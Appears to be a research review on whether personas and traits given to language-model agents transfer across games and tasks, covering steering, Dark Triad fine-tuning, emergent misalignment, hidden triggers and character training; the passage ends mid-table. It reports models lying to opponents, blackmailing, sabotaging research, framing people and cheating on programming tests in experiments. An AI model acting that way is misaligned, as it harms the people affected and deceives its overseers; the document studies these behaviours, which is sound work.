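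Steering away from altruism did not reliably make the model more selfish. Its choices became slightly more self-interested as β fell to −2, but with stronger negative steering it offered more money again in the dictator and ultimatum games. This reversal may be partly a breakdown, because the model's answers became less coherent at extreme settings. Keluskar and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry with persona prompts, where low agreeableness strongly affected teams of agents and high agreeableness hardly did. They explain this by arguing that training has already made these models about as cooperative as they can be. The same reasoning fits Qwen, which kept $85 of its $100 by default and so had much more room to become generous than greedy. If this is right, the size of a trait's effect depends on how agents behave in that game without the trait, so a small effect in one game does not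 mean the trait is weaker there.

Forgiveness transferred much less well. Sun and Zhang tested one forgiveness direction in eight scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the steered answers more forgiving in every game. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, a game about punishment and one about choosing a partner. After a betrayal in the trust game, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and mention the possible profit from sending more.

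Some of these failures may be due to the design of the games. A forgiving but careful person could also send only a small payment after a betrayal. In the partner game, both candidates' records came from games with other players, so the agent had nothing to forgive. The games' design is a less convincing explanation for the result in the punishment game. There, the other player had taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the agent could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. A forgiving agent should keep its $5, but steering towards forgiveness made the model's choices more punitive.

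Anyone who read only the model's explanations would have concluded that forgiveness had transferred to all the games. For altruism, the gap between explanations and behaviour was smaller. In the compensation game, the judge's altruism rating tripled as β increased from 0 to 5, while the payment rose by only 50%.

Other ways of giving a model a profile may change its choices less. Palmer (2025), an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that persona prompts had a limited effect on how models divided money. Activation steering, or a task description that hid the social side, shifted models more reliably towards keeping the money.

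### Selfish personas as proposers and responders

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested the same persona prompts in both roles of the ultimatum game. The prompts described five levels of the Dark Factor, the selfish core that the Dark Triad and other antisocial traits share. They ranged from an agent that rarely harms others and puts fairness first to one that ruthlessly pursues its own interests and is willing to inflict harm. The researchers gave these personas to 17 open models and collected over 400,000 decisions. Proposers chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €32 of it, and responders decided whether to accept an offer of €8.

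The share of proposers who offered an equal split fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. Responders accepted the unfair offer about 80% of the time, with no steady trend across the five levels. Their written justifications did change, and Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personas affected what responders said but not their motives.

The results don't establish this, because both harmless and ruthless responders have a good reason to accept. Accepting lets a harmless responder avoid taking €32 from the proposer, and gets a ruthless one €8 instead of nothing. If each acts in character, both will usually accept, but they will justify it differently because their reasons differ. The proposers' choices also made sense for a selfish player. Proposing to keep €32 earns more on average than an equal split if responders accept more than 62.5% of the time (20/32), and at 80%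 acceptance it earns an average of €25.60.

Ferraz and colleagues rightly stated a prediction for each role in advance. They expected more selfish personas to accept more often as responders, as they said people do. But elsewhere the paper says that people with high Dark Factor scores reject more often. It reports a human odds ratio of 0.40 for acceptance, which means that the odds of accepting fall by 60% for each unit of the trait. In the working-paper version, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) also describe people with high scores as more punitive. The prediction for the models therefore seems to contradict the human data it was based on.

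Giving models the same five personas in a game where the responder can punish an unfair proposer without losing money would show whether the ruthless persona makes them selfish or spiteful. A considerate agent should refrain from punishing, a spiteful agent should punish, and a purely selfish agent has no reason to prefer either. Ferraz and colleagues mention such a game, in which people with high Dark Factor scores were strongly punitive.

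### A profile that changes during play

An agent's personality profile may also change during a game. Chang and colleagues had groups of three language models play five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt, with a conversation before each decision. They used the same default, benevolent and malicious prompts in all three games. This design is good for testing whether a persona's effects carry over from one game to another, but the main results combine the games and cover only the default player's answers to personality questions before and after playing.

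After games in which every player had the default prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with agreeable statements fell by 17 percentage points and its Machiavellianism score rose by 6. When one of the other two players was benevolent and the other malicious, agreement fell by 32 points and Machiavellianism rose by 36. By contrast, the agreeableness of gpt-oss-120b did not change, and Qwen2.5-72B became less Machiavellian. These are self-reports, so they do not show that Llama would have played its next game more ruthlessly. But they are a reason to start each game in a fresh conversation when testing transfer, because the first game may otherwise alter the model's profile.

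Repeating the default prompt at every turn increased the drop in Llama's agreeableness to 46 points. Chang and colleagues argue that this happens because the prompt leaves out the cooperative traits the model has by default. A simpler reason may be that the default prompt begins by telling the model it is a competitive game player. When the researchers also repeated statements that matched the model's original traits, its agreeableness fell by only 6 points.

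### Evidence from single games

Most experiments on personas and strategy use one game. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-Nemo up or down on each of the Big Five. It played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs in years of prison: one year each for mutual cooperation, three each for mutual defection, and five for a player who cooperates alone while the other goes free. The payoffs never changed, but the opponents did. These are the median rates:

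| Behaviour | Opponent | No steering | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates despite defection (exploitability) | always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates when the opponent returns to cooperation (forgiveness) | random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects in response to defection (retaliation) | random | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Agreeableness made the model less inclined to retaliate and easier to exploit. It cooperated in 44% of rounds with an opponent that always defected. At that rate, an agent serves about 39 years over ten rounds, compared with 30 for one that always defects. The agreeable model did adjust somewhat to its opponent, since it cooperated after about three quarters of the defections by an opponent that played at random. In a version where players announced their moves, the unsteered model lied about its move 70% of the time. With high agreeableness, it lied 0% of the time to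 an altruistic opponent and 10% of the time to a selfish one. Ong and colleagues therefore show that the effect persists across opponents, but not that it persists across games.

Agreeableness has similar effects on other models. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) found that it was the main trait driving cooperation in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, again in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, the effect also depended on how well a model reasons strategically. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash could move around and change neighbours, and their assigned agreeableness correlated at 0.55 with how often they cooperated, accounting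 for about 30% of the variance.

Studies should also check that irrelevant traits have little effect, since a model might behave differently whenever it has any persona. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varied three traits from HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, and recorded how much models gave in the dictator game. Emotionality made little difference to giving, as in studies of people.

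These experiments show that agreeableness often increases cooperation. But each used different models and a different way of inducing the trait, so they don't show that an agreeable agent that cooperates in one kind of game would also cooperate in another.

A game can also give a persona too few chances to change behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 personas to four small open models. The models played a game with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where "split" meant cooperating and "steal" meant defecting. Their opponent was GPT-4.1 mini, which had no instructions about strategy. Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most sessions, so the choice of model limited how much any persona could affect the results.

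The Hugo persona retaliates if someone betrays him. With an opponent that nearly always splits, Hugo has little to retaliate against and may look as cooperative as a trusting persona. The "analytical" personas exploited the opponent most, but there were only two of them. The 160 sessions also appear to include just one for each combination of persona, model and randomness setting. Leon and colleagues tested no other game. An opponent that steals at planned moments would have tested several of their personas better.

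A persona's effect on play can depend on how the persona is converted into a strategy. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) had 50 personas compete in PERIL, a board game of world conquest similar to Risk. Each agent played by priorities set before the game, such as whether to attack the strongest player. When GPT-4o chose the priorities directly from a persona, the correlation between how strategic the persona sounded and how well it played was close to zero (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs). When GPT-4o instead answered a questionnaire in character and a fixed rule converted the answers into priorities, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.40.

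This study also used a single game, and its results concern skill more than playing style. A persona's willingness to take risks did not predict success, but risk-takers could play differently from cautious players without winning more often. To find out whether the trait affected play, Licato and colleagues would have had to count risky attacks.

### One persona in four conversations

Han and colleagues used identical Big Five prompts outside formal games, in four kinds of conversation. Agents took part in the refund dispute and the decision about which artworks to save, answered casual ice-breaking questions, and responded to someone in distress, for example after failing an exam. Their conversation partner never had a persona.

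The personas affected wording about equally in all four conversations. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7. This is a little surprising, because a refund dispute would probably contain fewer cheerful words than small talk. But when a language model judged personality with access to the context, the differences between the personas were clearer in ice-breaking and the artwork decision than in the other two conversations.

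Agreeableness also changed how much agents conceded. In the refund dispute, agreeable buyers lowered their demand by over 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers lowered theirs by less than 10%. In the artwork task, each agent ranked five works and faced a partner who started with the reverse ranking. Agreeable agents changed their rankings by about 6 or 7 points and disagreeable ones by less than 3, on a measure where a complete reversal would score 12. This is the study's best evidence of transfer, since the trait had the same effect on decisions in a hostile task and a cooperative one. However, the prompts called agreeable agents "cooperative" and disagreeable ones "argumentative", so agents may partly have been following a description of the behaviour.

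The rates of agreement are much less regular:

| Trait | Refund dispute, high | Refund dispute, low | Artwork ranking, high | Artwork ranking, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Three traits (conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism) have opposite effects in the two tasks. But each condition had only about ten conversations, so every difference in the refund dispute amounts to one or two agreements. The reversal for extraversion may not exist, because the paper's text gives the figure for introverted buyers as about 10%, not 20%. The gap for neuroticism in the artwork task is larger, at nine agreements against three. A gap that size would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, but it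 is the largest of ten differences, so chance is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests.

### Adaptation or inconsistency

Han and colleagues see the variation as human-like adaptation, in line with Whole Trait Theory. They point out that extraverts may be sociable among friends and assertive, even aggressive, in a negotiation. This hypothesis is reasonable, but if assertiveness prevents extraverted buyers from reaching agreements, they should be reluctant to concede. Instead, they lowered their demands by about 20 to 25%, far more than disagreeable buyers did.

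Neuroticism poses a similar problem. Anxious agents may have agreed so often about the artworks because they wanted to end the argument. But anxious buyers conceded less than 10% in the refund dispute, so we would also need to explain why anxiety makes an agent give in to one partner and resist another. Until someone tests such an explanation on new conversations, we have no good reason to call the difference adaptation rather than inconsistency.

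If an agent is adapting to its situation, its behaviour should change when a relevant feature of the situation changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. The experimenter could keep the wording of the refund dispute but raise the buyer's penalty for leaving without a deal. Assertive buyers who are adapting should then concede more, whereas changing the product from a shirt to a lamp should make no difference. If changing the product affects behaviour as much as changing the penalty, the variation is probably inconsistency. A salary negotiation would be a further test, because the agent again wants something that the other side is reluctant to give. If that goal explains the effect of extraversion in the refund dispute, extraversion should have a similar effect in the salary negotiation.

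In a formal game, changing a single payoff can change which action fits a persona. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described above, a selfish agent facing a constant defector should defect, because it earns 1 point instead of 0. If the experimenter raises the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 2, the selfish agent should cooperate. A considerate agent with a weight of 0.5 should cooperate in both versions. A model with a selfish persona that keeps defecting in the new version earns one point less per round than it could, so it is probably acting out the word "selfish" instead of pursuing its own interest.

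## Traits trained into a model's weights

The strongest evidence that a trait given to a model can generalise comes from fine-tuning, where models trained on narrow examples also behaved differently in situations that were not in the examples.

### Models trained on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues turned personality questionnaires into training data. Each example asks the model how it would respond to a statement and gives the answer as "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scores higher on the trait. They used 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. They changed some statements so that each answer was right half the time, because otherwise a model might have learned just to agree.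 No example told the model to lie or to harm anyone.

The researchers then gave the models some of the tests that 318 people had taken in the first part of the study. The table compares the Machiavellian models with the same seven models before fine-tuning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score on a new questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Approves of harm that serves a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% |
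| Approves of harm that does not | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| Lies to gain at another player's expense | 34% | 48% |

The new questionnaire shares no statements with the training sets, but it asks about the same traits, so it is the least demanding of these tests. The moral dilemmas are further removed from the training data. In half of them, harming someone leads to a better outcome, so utilitarians and people who think such harm is wrong in itself disagree about what to do. In the other half, both would reject the harm. In the lying test, the model knows the payoffs and sends a message to a player who doesn't. The 34% and 48% in the table correspond to the paper's figures of 1.03 and 1.43 lies in three trials.

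Lulla and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models became worse at following instructions because they had overfitted to the short answers in the training data. If this damage made a model answer yes-or-no questions at random, it would lie half the time and approve of harm without a greater benefit half the time, close to the 48% and 54% in the table. But random answers don't explain the other two results, because they would have put approval of beneficial harm at about 50% and the questionnaire score near 3, the middle of the scale. Training on the opposite answers also lowered the questionnaire scores below those of the original models. So the training did make the models more antisocial, though the results for lying and for harm without a greater benefit may exaggerate the change.

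### Machiavellian or generally antisocial

It is less clear that each model acquired the trait its training set was meant to induce. These are the scores on the new questionnaire, with the change from the original models in brackets:

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
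| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |

All of these models scored highest on Machiavellianism, and so did those trained on all three traits at once (3.99). This is partly because the original models already scored highest on it, so the changes in score are more informative. Training for Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores by 1.70, more than training for psychopathy did.

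These nine changes, which average +1.21, can be divided into parts in the same way as agents' behaviour across games. Some training sets raised all the scores more than others did, and some scores rose more than others whatever the training. With both effects subtracted, the trait that a set was meant to induce rose by only an extra 0.05 for Machiavellianism, 0.22 for narcissism and 0.04 for psychopathy, so nearly all of what the models learned was a shared antisocial profile.

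The other tests give some evidence of separate traits. Narcissistic models lied most, in 54% of trials, and their scores for understanding other people's emotions rose from 3.62 to 4.16, while the Machiavellian models' scores did not change. Both results match the human data, and neither would be expected if training had simply made the models bad in general. The Machiavellian models fit their label less well, since they lied the least of the three even though strategic manipulation defines the trait. Among the human participants, Machiavellianism was associated with approving of harm for a greater good and hardly at all with approving of other harm, but the Machiavellian models changed more on other harm (32 percentage points) than on harm for a greater good (22).

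People in the study also played three interactive games. They pumped up a balloon for money that they lost if it burst, placed bets, and competed by stealth to control shared resources. Lulla and colleagues didn't test the models on these games because the games need feedback over many turns, which their single-question tests couldn't provide, and because the games had predicted dark traits poorly in people. But many of the experiments above show that language models can play games over many turns. The lying test has payoffs for two players, but it ends after one message. So nobody knows whether a model trained on 36 questionnaire answers would form an alliance and break it when that became profitable, as most people would expect from the word "Machiavellian".

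### Emergent misalignment

Other narrow training sets have had similarly broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The tendency was fairly weak. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and 6% of the answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

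Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever gave it, since writing insecure code is helpful when it's for a course but not when it's slipped into someone's program.

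*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A reward, being a single number, contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already present in the model.

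### Personas as directions

The leading explanation is that models represent personas as directions in their activations, and that narrow training can shift a model along one of them. Researchers find such a direction, v, in the same way as for activation steering:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Steering with strength α changes each activation h to

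h′ = h + αv

The same direction, v, can also be used to measure activations. The position of an activation h along v is (h · v) / |v|, where h · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding components and |v| is the length of v.

Real activations have thousands of components, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for reckless answers and (1, −1) for careful ones, so v = (3, 4), with a length of 5. An activation of (2, 1) has a position of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. Steering with α = 0.5 changes the activation to (3.5, 3), at position 4.5. Now suppose that fine-tuning, without steering, changes the model's average activation on the same questions from (2, 1) to (3.2, 1.6). Its position rises from 2 to 3.2, so the training has made the model more reckless by this measure.

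In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues named such directions persona vectors. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. Even training on maths problems with invalid solutions moved models towards "evil".

Wang and colleagues explain why narrow training would have this effect. Training changes the weights to make the example answers more probable. It can make insecure code more probable by teaching the model something specific about Python, or by shifting the model towards the kind of speaker who would write such code. The model already has representations of malicious and careless speakers, because its original training text contains many of them. Shifting towards one of them makes all the example answers more probable. Such speakers also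 give bad advice about money and medicine, so the model begins to do the same.

To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activity had risen sharply, and steered the model with each one. One of the ten features with the strongest effects was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

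Nadaf ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-14B. The model read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the words of the answer could not cause the difference in activations. Nadaf combined such differences into a small set of persona directions. Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but this fell to 0% when Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

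The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which left nothing to spread. The result from adding the directions does not have this problem. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also induced misalignment by steering individual features, at rates of up to 62% across four open models.

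There is good evidence that narrow training can activate a broad persona, but such personas probably vary in more ways than how good or evil they are. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions without more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm produced factual errors. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, and models trained on bad advice did more to harm users. The training data therefore affected which antisocial tendencies appeared, as it did to a small extent in the Dark Triad models. Lulla and colleagues didn't look for persona directions in those models, so it is only a plausible guess that the same mechanism was at work.

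The parts of a persona do not necessarily all change together. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but still identified as aligned AI systems. A questionnaire would have detected the change in the first group but could easily have missed it in the second.

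A trait trained into a model's weights can also be undone quickly. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% within 35 training steps. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

### Triggers and familiar formats

A low score after such a repair may only mean that the test did not include the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were harmless. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. The researchers then added a reference to the sea:

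| Question | Standard version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip (fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The model's misbehaviour spread well beyond recipes, but only in conversations about the sea. A trait can therefore affect many kinds of behaviour yet appear only in certain contexts. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly report spread across kinds of behaviour. A general disposition must also appear across contexts, so this model's disposition was only conditional.

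The cue that brings out a trait can also be an output format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 25.0% when a prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate under the same prompt was 22.3%. The harmless chat had confined the trait to contexts that resembled the insecure-code examples, but had hardly weakened it there.

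The persona account can explain this if a model can also learn when to adopt a persona. If all the examples are bad, nothing in the training data limits the new persona to some contexts. Once the data includes good answers to ordinary questions, a model that behaves badly everywhere fits those answers poorly. The model fits both kinds of example best if it links the bad persona to whatever distinguishes the bad examples, such as fish or Python.

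Some of these links are hard to predict. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with a prompt that excuses bad behaviour, then leave the prompt out afterwards. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given this prompt and almost never without it. But they also did so at substantial rates when given "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, so similar wording was apparently enough. The rates varied greatly between training runs, so a tester could not have worked out the triggers from the training data alone.

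The standard test also missed misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on legitimate requests for insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues phrased their test questions like those requests, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. In some cases, further training reduced misalignment rather than just hiding it. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code alone, training on 10,000 examples of good chat reduced its misaligned answers to 0.41% even in the Python format. That rate was low, though still about ten times the rate without the format.

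These results also affect how far one can trust the Dark Triad experiment. Lulla and colleagues trained their models on short answers to statements, then tested them on short answers to statements and dilemmas. The subject matter differed between training and testing, but the format was much the same. A Machiavellian model might behave much better when writing a report or running a long negotiation. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same dilemmas in short questions and in longer tasks, then comparing the results.

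### Neurons for a trait and a topic

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked for conditional traits inside two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning them. They prompted each model to answer questions on 30 topics with a high or a low level of a Big Five trait. For every neuron (a single unit of the network) and every topic, they calculated

ΔP = share of the time the neuron is active with the high-trait prompt − share with the low-trait prompt

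A neuron counted as a persona neuron for a given trait and topic if its ΔP was above 10 percentage points or below −10. Questions on the same topic produced similar patterns, but the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as two different traits. If traits worked identically everywhere, the same neurons should have behaved similarly across topics. Wei and colleagues see these results as a parallel to the stable if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children.

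The parallel may be weaker than it looks. The researchers compared topics by how active the persona neurons were, not by how much the personality prompt changed their activity. A neuron may be more active in any answer about cooking than in any answer about law, whatever the personality. They also sorted questions by topic with a statistical method designed to find whatever best separates labelled groups, which tends to make the groups look distinct.

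Their steering experiment is a better test of whether the topic matters. For each new question, they strengthened the persona neurons from the most similar topics, and GPT-4o rated how clearly the answers showed the trait. The answers averaged 9.59 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that doesn't select neurons by topic. Openness accounted for nearly all of the gain, rising from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly. Using one set of neurons per trait worked almost as well as choosing a set to suit the topic. This suggests that the traits are largely general, with some adjustment to the situation, at least in how answers sound. Neither method was tested on agents' actions.

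### Training a good character

Developers have tried to use this kind of generalisation to give models good traits, which they call character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full method and tests it on three small models with 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered questions while following the constitution, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these as well.

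The change went somewhat beyond what the constitutions described. When the models could choose which of two traits to adopt in a conversation, they chose the intended traits more often and also avoided opposite traits that the constitutions had not mentioned. When the models were told to stop role-playing, they also kept their personas better, on average, than models given personas through prompts or steering. But all of these tests took place in conversation, and many of the differences were in tone. For example, when asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all declined to help, each in its own style.

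Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested transfer from conversation to action directly, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could use tools to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The original model did so in 22% of cases. The researchers compared several sets of training data:

| Training data | Similarity to the tests | Harmful actions |
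|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in a similar dilemma | high | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | high | 3% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | low | about 1% |

The advice was all chat, in which the AI had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. Yet training on it worked best, with about a tenth as much text as the sets of similar dilemmas, and also led to better behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate of harmful actions rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely.

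A model that rarely misbehaves on the tests may have changed only in situations like them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would look the same.

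Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were about blackmail. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, so the effect carried over but was far from complete. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. They also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, so part of its good behaviour evidently depended on the name.

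Traits trained with reinforcement learning have transferred to new environments. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in realistic conversations, which made up 5% of its training. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. It improved on the MACHIAVELLI text games and on AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks, so the effect extended beyond conversation.

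In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This rise is the best evidence of a trained trait appearing in a quite different kind of task. But 0.40 is still a low score, and the model's improvement on a general misalignment test, from 0.84 to 0.88, could easily be due to chance.

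The training behind these gains may have strengthened several separate tendencies at once rather than one general good character. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11, so a model that did well on one was only slightly more likely to do well on another.

### Where character training failed to carry over

Results were less encouraging for a smaller model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so any sign of them must come from the training. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They also cheated less on written tasks with an exploitable grading rule.

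The rules had little effect in agentic tasks. The trained models cheated on impossible programming problems about as often as the original. In dilemmas like those Kutasov and colleagues used, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third about as often. The models had clearly learned the constitution, so a failure to learn it can't explain the small effect.

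The two studies also disagree about whether giving reasons helps. In Anthropic's experiments, explaining why an action was right worked much better than just showing the action. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between three constitutions: one that gave no reasons, one that appealed to its own authority, and one that derived the rules from American interests. But teaching a model that "honesty serves American interests" is rather different from training it on careful advice about a real dilemma. The studies also used different models, amounts of data and training methods, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

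The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates hardly differed. In another experiment, all the models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Simultaneously rewarding them for following the constitution in ordinary conversation did not reduce the cheating.

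Some of the character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated on the written tasks about half as often as the original model. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded, even when the new training didn't reward breaking any rule.

The models' written reasoning suggests that a rule can remain but lose its effect when a model applies it to fewer situations. The character-trained models still referred to the rule against harm, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same training, argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers.

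## Traits that models show without being given any

Training leaves habits in a model even when nobody has tried to give it a character. Users often describe one AI agent as cautious and another as chatty, though neither has a persona prompt. If such habits persist across different kinds of work, then a tendency stored in a model's weights can be fairly general, and deliberately induced traits can be judged against that standard. Researchers have looked for these habits in models' behaviour and in their self-reports, with very different results.

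### Records of agents at work

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) from 21 public benchmarks. The trajectories covered 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, web browsing, office work and dialogue. The benchmarks were meant to measure ability, so the agents were doing ordinary work rather than answering questions about personality. The researchers dropped runs that were very short, involved several agents or used specially fine-tuned models. They kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that runs the model in a loop). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

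They turned each trajectory into numbers describing its actions and its language. For actions, they had the open model gpt-oss-120b read all 947,383 steps and label short quotations from each one as planning, reasoning, executing, evaluating or one of six other kinds of behaviour. From these labels they calculated 211 "functional" features, such as how much of a run is planning, or how often planning follows evaluation. For language, they used the word-counting program LIWC-22 to calculate 107 "linguistic" features, such as the share of words like "we" and "us".

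The raw numbers are a poor measure of a model's own tendencies, because some tasks call for more planning than others and some harnesses include instructions to plan at every step. For each feature, the researchers therefore estimated the effects of the task and the harness separately and subtracted both. In an invented example, planning makes up 30% of a model's behaviour in a coding task, where the task and harness together add 12 percentage points, and 14% in a dialogue, where they take away 6. The adjusted figures are 18% and 20%, so the model counts as almost perfectly consistent even though it plans about half as much in the dialogue.

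A trait in this study is therefore a tendency to do more of something than other models would in the same setting. The results show how consistently models rank against each other across settings, but not how much any one model's behaviour changes between a coding task and a conversation.

### Three filters

A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait.

| Test | What the researchers calculated | Threshold | Features left |
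|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 318 |
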